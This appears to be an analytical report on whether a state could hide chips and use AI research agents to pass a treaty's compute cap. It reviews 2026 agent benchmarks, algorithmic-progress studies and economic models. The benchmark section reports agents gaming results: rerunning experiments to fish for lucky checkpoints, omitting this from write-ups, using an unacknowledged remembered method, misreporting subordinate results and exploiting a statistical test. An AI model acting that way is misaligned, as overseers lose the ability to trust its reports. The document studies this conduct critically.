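A comparison of the two routes should cover hidden stocks from 1,000 to 100,000 H100e, and treat half a million or more as the result of failed audits. Even the top of this range assumes thorough inspections, because leaving only 100,000 H100e hidden worldwide would require inspectors to account for 99.5 percent of the chips that existed at the end of 2025. The task looks more manageable for a single country. China had about 1.8 million H100e at that time, including smuggled chips, so 100,000 would be between 5 and 6 percent of its stock and 10,000 would be about half a percent. Reducing the hidden stock to 1,000 would require nearly perfect records, because physical searches could not be relied on to find so few chips.

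These figures are well below the smuggling estimates because export controls are much weaker than an audited treaty. China never agreed to them, and American officials cannot inspect Chinese data centres. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips, however it got them, and admit inspectors. A company that wanted to keep using smuggled chips for its ordinary business would have a strong reason to declare them.

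Export controls also leave much of the checking to the companies that profit from the sales. McGuire says Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. An auditor who compared its orders with its finances would have had reason to ask where the chips were going.

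A government that wanted to keep chips back would be more capable than private smugglers, because it could order its own companies to falsify their records. Audits work best when the seller and the buyer answer to different governments, since inspectors can then check one set of records against the other. That is possible for Nvidia chips in China, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, and Huawei and its customers both answer to Beijing. American chips in American data centres raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and could give inspectors its own production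 figures to check against the American records.

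## What AI research agents have discovered in tests so far

Hidden chips are useful for secret AI research only if the agents running on them can find better training methods. In public tests from the second half of 2026, agents handled almost all the engineering in AI research, and they improved existing methods when a program could score each attempt. They were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, and none invented a training method as good as a recent one developed by people.

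### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI ran the test that most resembles a secret project's work. It asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to develop a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. The models started from a strong existing method and had to do all the work themselves, from thinking of ideas to writing the code and analysing the results. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, which is 125 chip-days if the GPUs were H100s.

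Epoch AI compared the techniques that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 developed with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times because Sol's technique made training much slower. A more generous reading gives Sol 35 percent. Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it already knew.

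These percentages measure improvements in test scores, not the efficiency gain E. Still, a project relying on either model would have gained very little from 125 chip-days of experiments.

Both models also overstated what they had done. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and random variation made a useless technique look better. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both write-ups also made the techniques sound more original than they were.

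Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully. A secret project would need either more staff for the checking, which would make a leak more likely, or more compute to repeat the agents' experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, from 2025, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of tasks.

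Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but their results are hard to interpret because the SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial copy of SDPO without acknowledging it. It had also searched the starting code for the technique's name. Its score therefore reflects memory as well as skill, and the test can't show whether it would have come up with the idea alone. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

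The failures are more informative than Astra's success. No model matched the original paper's score, even when it remembered the paper or the researchers supplied the text. Agents apparently have trouble making a known method work as well as its inventors did, which would handicap a secret project, since it would presumably begin with published ideas. It would not matter whether the project's agents had invented a method or remembered it, as long as it was better than what the project already had. But remembered methods are less useful to a state that wants to pass the permitted frontier, because the leading developers know them too.

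These results come from one task with one human method, SDPO, as the standard, and SDPO may be unusually hard or easy to match. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other methods. They also think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Working without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a research question, whereas Epoch AI's agents knew which score they had to raise. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

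Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two research problems for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for GPUs. One was to find out whether changes to a model's weights can isolate and control its personality traits. The other was to create an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

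The research was poor. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and decided that no signal from inside the model could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". It never changed course, although it had 110 hours left before its original deadline.

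More computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded mainly by adding caveats. A secret project whose agents behaved like this could have a good idea early and discard it, and it would have no outside researchers to try the idea again.

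These agents were more honest than those in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to disguise a weak result. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent was instructed to double-check their work and caught every case. This suggests a project could automate some of the checking, although it would still have to trust the main agent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which the team discloses as a possible bias. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

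Neither question was about training efficiency, which is a bigger limitation for the research route. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving something measurable. If steady improvement is enough, the agents' lack of judgement matters much less.

### Improving something measurable

Agents have done best on problems where a program can score every attempt. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system bases its next proposals on the best ones. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel (a low-level program that runs on the chip itself) that Google used to train its frontier Gemini models. The new kernel was 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

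A saving of 1 percent is valuable to a company that trains very large models, but it reduces the chip-days for a training run by a factor of only about 1.01. A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, so it lets a secret project manage with slightly fewer chips but does not help it fit a stronger model under a cap on training operations.

The largest public test of agents on training methods is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. The company ran 18 models 153 times on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model of 124 million weights to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200s, which match the H100's peak speed but have more memory. The longest runs lasted more than eight days, or about 70 chip-days. The agents had no internet access, but they knew that a better method existed.

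| | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 3,290 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

The results depend heavily on the seed model. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, beat every OpenAI model in the test, so models other than the best American ones are also plausible choices. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day, or about 8 percent of the gap.

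Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Almost every model arrived at the same successful ideas, all similar to ones in published research. The better models differed in how they experimented, repeating borderline trials before deciding and returning to failed ideas once other parts of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. The weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one trial, as did the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Since the models kept finding the same ideas, running many more copies might duplicate a lot of work.

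The contest also made cheating difficult. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from random starting points it could not alter, and a fixed program checked the average. Prime Intellect added these rules after agents in earlier experiments exploited the statistical test. An AI monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports. A secret project could adopt the same rules, but it would need eight training runs to confirm each result.

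If every step uses the same amount of compute, Fable 5's result corresponds to an E of about 1.2, and the human record to about 1.27. The contest measures only the number of steps, so an entry that uses more compute per step can look more efficient than it is. To reach an E of ten, a project would need about twelve separate gains as large as Fable 5's, and they would all have to work in combination and at the scale of the final run.

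Other speedruns show that results depend heavily on what the agents can look up. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's agents could see other people's entries, and they beat a human record. In a similar contest by the company Intology, agents without internet access had 2.7 days on eight H100s, or about 22 chip-days. They recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans had made in five months.

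Agents have also done well in post-training. Kirgis and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in April 2026 in which parallel agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than people in a limited comparison. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Luna is a commercial product, so this was real training work, and Sol's instructions were fairly vague, according to the news site The Decoder. But carrying out a company's post-training is a different task from finding a way to do it with a tenth of the compute.

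### From quick scores to frontier training

An agent needs less judgement when it can score its work quickly. It can try a change without knowing whether it makes sense, then discard it if it fails. Hundreds of bad guesses do little harm when each trial uses few resources. The person who designed the contest has already made the hard decisions about what to improve and how to measure it.

Researchers who want to change how frontier models are trained have no such score. They care about how good a model will be after a run that may take millions of chip-days. Nobody can repeat such a run hundreds of times, so they test ideas on smaller models and judge which results will hold at full size. They must also decide what kind of change to look for. An agent that only adjusts the settings of an existing method may improve it considerably, but it would not discover a different way for models to learn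 from their mistakes. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from its speedrun would work in larger models.

Tests closer to real model development take much more compute. OpenRSI, a project preparing a set of such tests, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, or 768 chip-days, for models of up to about 2.5 billion weights. A post-training task on a larger model takes 869 chip-days. Each is more than ten times the longest run in Prime Intellect's test, but still tiny by frontier standards. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e could do one such run a day, or run through the entire experiment budget of one of Epoch AI's agents in three hours.

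Even a modest stock of hidden chips could therefore run far more attempts than the published tests did, but the project would still have to work out which ones had succeeded. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders. In a secret project, validation would use some of the compute available for experiments. People disagree about how much of that compute could be replaced by more agents or better judgement.

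### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies describe much more automation than these tests suggest. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Google says AI is involved to some degree in almost all of its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas.

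These figures measure how much work the companies delegate. The share of code counts lines or changes regardless of who decided what to write, and it can rise because agents write more code than people would have. The 26 percent figure is more relevant to a secret project because it covers finished work, but it depends on what Anthropic counts as high-level supervision. Anthropic also stated in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". That is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions people still make, because a few choices about what to research could matter more than all the others.

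OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Outside tests also found that agents are much better at some parts of the job than at others. Some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, so inference compute for research is already a significant cost.

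Companies choose different tasks and definitions, so their figures are hard to compare. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research.

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

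Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

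Doubling the pace of research is still far from doing research without people. Anthropic's agents work alongside expert staff and have access to a frontier company's compute, and METR measured the improvement that all three produced together. Nobody has published a figure for how much the agents would have achieved alone.

In the outside tests, agents most lacked the judgement to recognise a promising idea and persist with it. But a secret project could get some of that judgement from a small team of experienced researchers, so the fully autonomous tests probably understate what such a project could do, while Anthropic's figures overstate it.

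### How quickly the results could become outdated

The tests may also understate what the models can do. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. These limits may have contributed to the model's failure in Epoch AI's test, though it came first in Prime Intellect's. A government that obtained an unrestricted version could have a better research agent than the outside testers had.

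It is also unclear whether models have reached the thresholds that AI companies set for automated research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed that company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

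The models' AI R&D capabilities are also improving fast and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

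A treaty would slow this improvement, but a secret project could still use the best seed model available when the treaty took effect. If governments had stopped training in the summer of 2026, a project would have started with agents that could run experiments well but often misjudged the results. Each year of open development before a treaty gives a secret project a better seed model, which it could keep using for as long as the treaty lasted.

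## What past advances cost to find, and where they paid off

The research route needs methods that a project can discover with few chips and that still help in a small final training run. Many past advances took little compute to discover, but the most valuable ones saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A small cluster might therefore be enough to discover similar methods but too small to benefit much from them.

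### What 36 advances cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* was the first attempt to measure how much compute it takes to develop better training methods. Peter Barnett, who wrote it, also helped draft MIRI's treaty. He catalogued 36 pretraining advances used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. The advances include the transformer itself, ways of cleaning up training text, and ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips.

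For each advance, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and calculated hardware capacity from the number and type of chips used. "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, and its reported experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One current chip could do that in about a day and a half.

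Nine of the advances took almost no operations to find, mostly because they rearrange the same arithmetic to run faster or use less memory. Researchers can test such a method in a few training steps, since the result should be identical to the original's, but they may need a lot of hardware. One scheme for dividing a model among chips needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

By the catalogue's figures, 24 of the 36 advances each took less than 10^22 FLOP across all their reported experiments. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use that much in a single training run without reporting it. The experiments for all 36 took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 57,000 chip-days, which is half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

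Barnett found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these advances. Limiting them to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The method may exaggerate the effect of a cap, because it rules out any advance whose inventors used more than the limit, even if they could have managed with less. On the other hand, hardware figures are missing for 13 advances, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP. The other two both exceeded eight H100s. The advance that took the most compute trains a model to predict several words ahead instead of one. Eight H100s would need about five years to repeat its experiments.

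The cost of an advance has also risen quickly. Among those that needed real training runs, operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year and hardware capacity by 2.14. Computing per dollar improved by only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. Sorting the catalogue by date shows how few of the recent advances were cheap:

| Published | Advances | Took less than 10^22 FLOP |
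|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 14 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 9 |
| 2024 | 8 | 1 |

If the trend continued to 2028, the median advance would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A single advance would then take two thirds as much compute as all the advances in the catalogue combined. But researchers with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they have to, so the trend partly reflects how much compute they had. The one 2024 advance that needed little compute, a better way to balance work between the parts of a model, took about 100 chip-days.

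### What the catalogue leaves out

Papers report the experiments that worked and rarely the failed attempts that came before. Barnett therefore treats these figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. If they used nine times as much compute on failures as on the published experiments, the total for the catalogue would be 570,000 chip-days, still only about a seventh of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

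Many of the papers also leave out the expensive step of confirming that a method works in a large model, which other teams often did later. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford the largest experiments but do not publish many of their methods, so the unpublished advances may have cost more to find than the catalogued ones.

Thirteen of the 36 advances do the same arithmetic more efficiently, like AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, so they would not help a secret project under a cap on operations. The catalogue records what it took to find each advance, but not how much the advance saved. A project could make many discoveries like these and still end up with a small E.

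### Why the savings depend on scale

The older estimate that training efficiency triples each year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which tested dozens of statistical models and found a wide range of plausible rates. It implies that better methods cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the methods responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

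The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. They replaced a component of a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9, which includes the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

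The individual savings multiply to 21.7, but the combined saving was smaller because the improvements overlapped. This is a problem for any project that relies on combining small improvements to reach a large E.

Even with published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a compute saving of only about 76-fold. So they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, to see whether the savings changed with scale. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

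They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better way of choosing a model's size would cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two advances, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together would cut compute by a factor of only about 20.

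The total is very uncertain because the experiments were tiny compared with the runs they were meant to predict. The trends for LSTMs and transformers have slightly different slopes, and changing that difference by up to 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent advances account for most of the total at both ends of that range. So a single figure for what an advance saves, such as the factor of 7.2 that the treaty's drafters cite for the transformer, can be right for only one size of run.

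### One method in small and large runs

The advance worth a factor of 3.7, for example, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. With a fixed number of operations, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on a larger model. In 2022, the DeepMind team behind a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate.

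Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the 2022 rule saves. It gives these results:

| Run under the 2020 rule | Saving | Equally good run under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2× | 8 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3× | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |

The better rule saves less than one chip-day on the smallest run and about 36,000 of 38,000 chip-days on the largest. These figures are calculations, not measurements, and they assume developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule exactly, which many may not have done.

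The value of such a method to a secret project depends on the size of the project's final run. A run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP could match one of 10^24 FLOP under the old rule, but a run of 8 × 10^19 FLOP would gain almost nothing. A project with a small cluster therefore has fewer operations and also benefits less from each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which better algorithms improve a model only as far as training compute allows. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms and still have to wait for more chips.

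E could still be large even if a method's gains depend on scale. A project that wants to match a very large run, and has enough compute for a moderately large one, might benefit more from a scale-dependent method than from an ordinary one. The smallest clusters, which inspectors are least likely to find, benefit least from such methods.

### Whether small experiments can reveal large savings

Scale-dependent methods are also harder to recognise. An agent that tested the 2022 rule at 10^20 FLOP would see a saving of about 20 percent, which it could easily mistake for random variation. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small models used to derive it. By Barnett's count, the work that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP, or 4,000 chip-days.

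Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that the improvements that help most at scale generally take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is an exception. It accounts for 72 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, but its inventors' reported experiments would take one and a half chip-days. They didn't need a huge run to notice its advantage, because it was already much better than LSTMs at the sizes they could train. Estimates of that advantage at the time range from a factor of 20 to 77.

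A project could also look for methods whose advantage grows with scale, by training models at several small sizes and extending the trend. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments, which showed that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, took three days on eight V100s. The V100 is an older chip roughly an eighth as fast as an H100, so the same work would take about three days on one H100.

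But they already knew which design had won, whereas research agents would have to choose among many candidates. A small error in the slope can change the predicted saving by a factor of seven or more. Small experiments could probably shorten the list, but the project would need larger ones before it relied on the result for its final run.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility, without giving an example, that some methods make small models worse and large models better. Agents that discard an idea after one poor trial, as several did in the public tests, would miss such a method. People can make the same mistake, so some useful methods may remain undiscovered because they look bad in small experiments.

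### How fast training methods are improving

Estimates of the overall pace differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things. The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI, which combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and compared models across years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level. It includes post-training and estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain per year.

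Experiments at a fixed, small size are the other extreme. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the total is a factor of 44.

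The table converts each estimate into the time it would take to reach a tenfold gain:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to reach a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^16 FLOP | 1.3× | 8.5 |
| Patel and Han, runs of 10^19 FLOP | 1.9× | 3.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs growing to 10^22 FLOP | 2.1× | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 3× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 estimate | 6× | 1.3 |
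| MIRI, catching up | 16–60× | 0.6–0.8 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods and use different measures, but the slowest estimates come from the smallest runs. The MIRI figure is for catching up, so it is the least relevant to a project meant to pass the permitted frontier.

Part of the faster efficiency gain at the frontier comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas. Notable models used about four times more compute each year, so an advance that works better at larger scale kept saving more compute for years after its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of growing transformers that appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would not get the gains that come from growth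 in compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3×. Testing the new methods at the original scale would have shown a gain of 2.5×. Companies probably measure progress over similarly short periods, so growth in compute has little time to inflate the result.

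That argument applies to a company whose training runs stay the same size, but a secret project would have to make its runs much smaller. A project that went from 10^26 FLOP to 10^23 could lose most of the benefit of a method that depends strongly on scale, even if a company that stayed at 10^26 would lose very little.

The latest evidence from a frontier company supports the faster estimates. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article of December 4, 2026, reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that level. If Kaplan is right, progress can continue without ever larger final runs.

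This is compatible with scale dependence. A run of nearly 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the draft treaty's ban threshold, and is large enough to benefit from methods that would do little for a small cluster. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress shows how much better methods can help a company that has plenty of compute to find them.

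Reinforcement learning is a large gap in the historical evidence, because the studies by Barnett and by Gundlach and colleagues cover only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. A secret project might find its best opportunities in reinforcement learning, but the pretraining studies can't show what resources they would require or whether they would work on a small cluster.

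### Whether history is a guide to a secret project

Researchers at many organisations made the catalogued advances over about a decade, and published their results for others to test and improve. DeepSeek, one of the strongest developers in the catalogue, invented only 5 of the 17 advances that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Even that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. A secret project could build on published methods, but so could the direct route, so only the project's own discoveries add to E.

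The discoveries that take the least compute may also have been made already. Researchers try easy ideas first, and the catalogue lists far fewer low-compute advances in 2024 than before 2022. Growth in available hardware could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that low-compute ideas are running out. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for different kinds of advances. Those advances might suit a project with few chips better than the ones that well-supplied companies pursued.

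Some improvements that take little compute to find may have gone unnoticed. Recent work found that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, works almost as well for transformers as the standard alternative when its settings are right. Researchers had long believed it was much worse. Agents can test settings continuously, and the speedruns suggest they are good at it.

A secret project could also try to improve its training data. Patel and Han's results suggest that small runs have gained more from data than from changes to the model, though their test used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they considered the evidence too uncertain. Sorting and rewriting text is mostly inference, so a project could do it on scattered chips, but it would still need training runs to find out whether the new text was better.

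Refinements to existing recipes, the kind of advance that agents have produced so far, have the least encouraging record. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements whose savings do not grow with scale had reduced compute needs by a factor of only 2.6 by 2023, with the whole field working on them. If a secret project's agents achieved the same gain, the research route would save chip-days only if inference and experiments together used less than about 62 percent of the chip-days of the direct run. A tenfold gain would probably require at least one discovery of a rarer kind, which no number of low-compute experiments can guarantee.

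## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A state can run research agents on small, scattered groups of hidden chips, but the agents must also test their ideas, which takes more chips. If extra agents can make up for a shortage of experiments, scattered chips are most of what a secret project needs. If they can't, experiments will limit the project's speed, and the agents will spend much of their time waiting for results.

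A secret project could have plenty of research labour. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's inference capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If its agents were as good as human experts, a project with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could therefore do the work of about 20,000 researchers, give or take a factor of ten. For comparison, MIRI's treaty drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total.

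### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use more computing per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises. At an elasticity of zero, the company needs the two in a fixed proportion, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

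The standard formula is the CES production function, whose initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let Y be the pace of research, X the experiment compute, L the amount of research labour, a the weight on experiments and σ the elasticity. Then:

Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes Y = X^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, X, L and Y all start at 1, and experiment compute (X) stays fixed while the number of researchers (L) grows. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves only the experiment term, so Y approaches (1/2)^(−1), which is 2. If σ is 0.8, then ρ is −1/4 and Y approaches (1/2)^(−4), which is 16. If σ is 1 or more, Y has no ceiling.

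| Elasticity | Pace with 10× the researchers | With 100× | With 1,000× | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | No ceiling |

A secret project has the opposite problem of starting with less experiment compute than a frontier developer. With a tenth as much, it would need 2.8 times as many researchers to match the developer's pace at an elasticity of 2, ten times as many at 1, and about 410 times as many at 0.8. At 0.5, it could not exceed a fifth of the developer's pace, however many researchers it had.

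Equal weights are only an illustration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if companies spend efficiently, an input's weight at their current mix of inputs equals its share of spending. It cites an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving computing the other two thirds of the weight lowers the ceilings from 2 and 16 to 1.5 and 5.

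### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI companies. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, including 11 from DeepMind. Over that period computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and they measured how the companies responded. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies:

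ln(X/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of computing)

The slope of that line is the elasticity, which would be about 2 if a 10 percent change in relative prices went with 20 percent more computing per employee.

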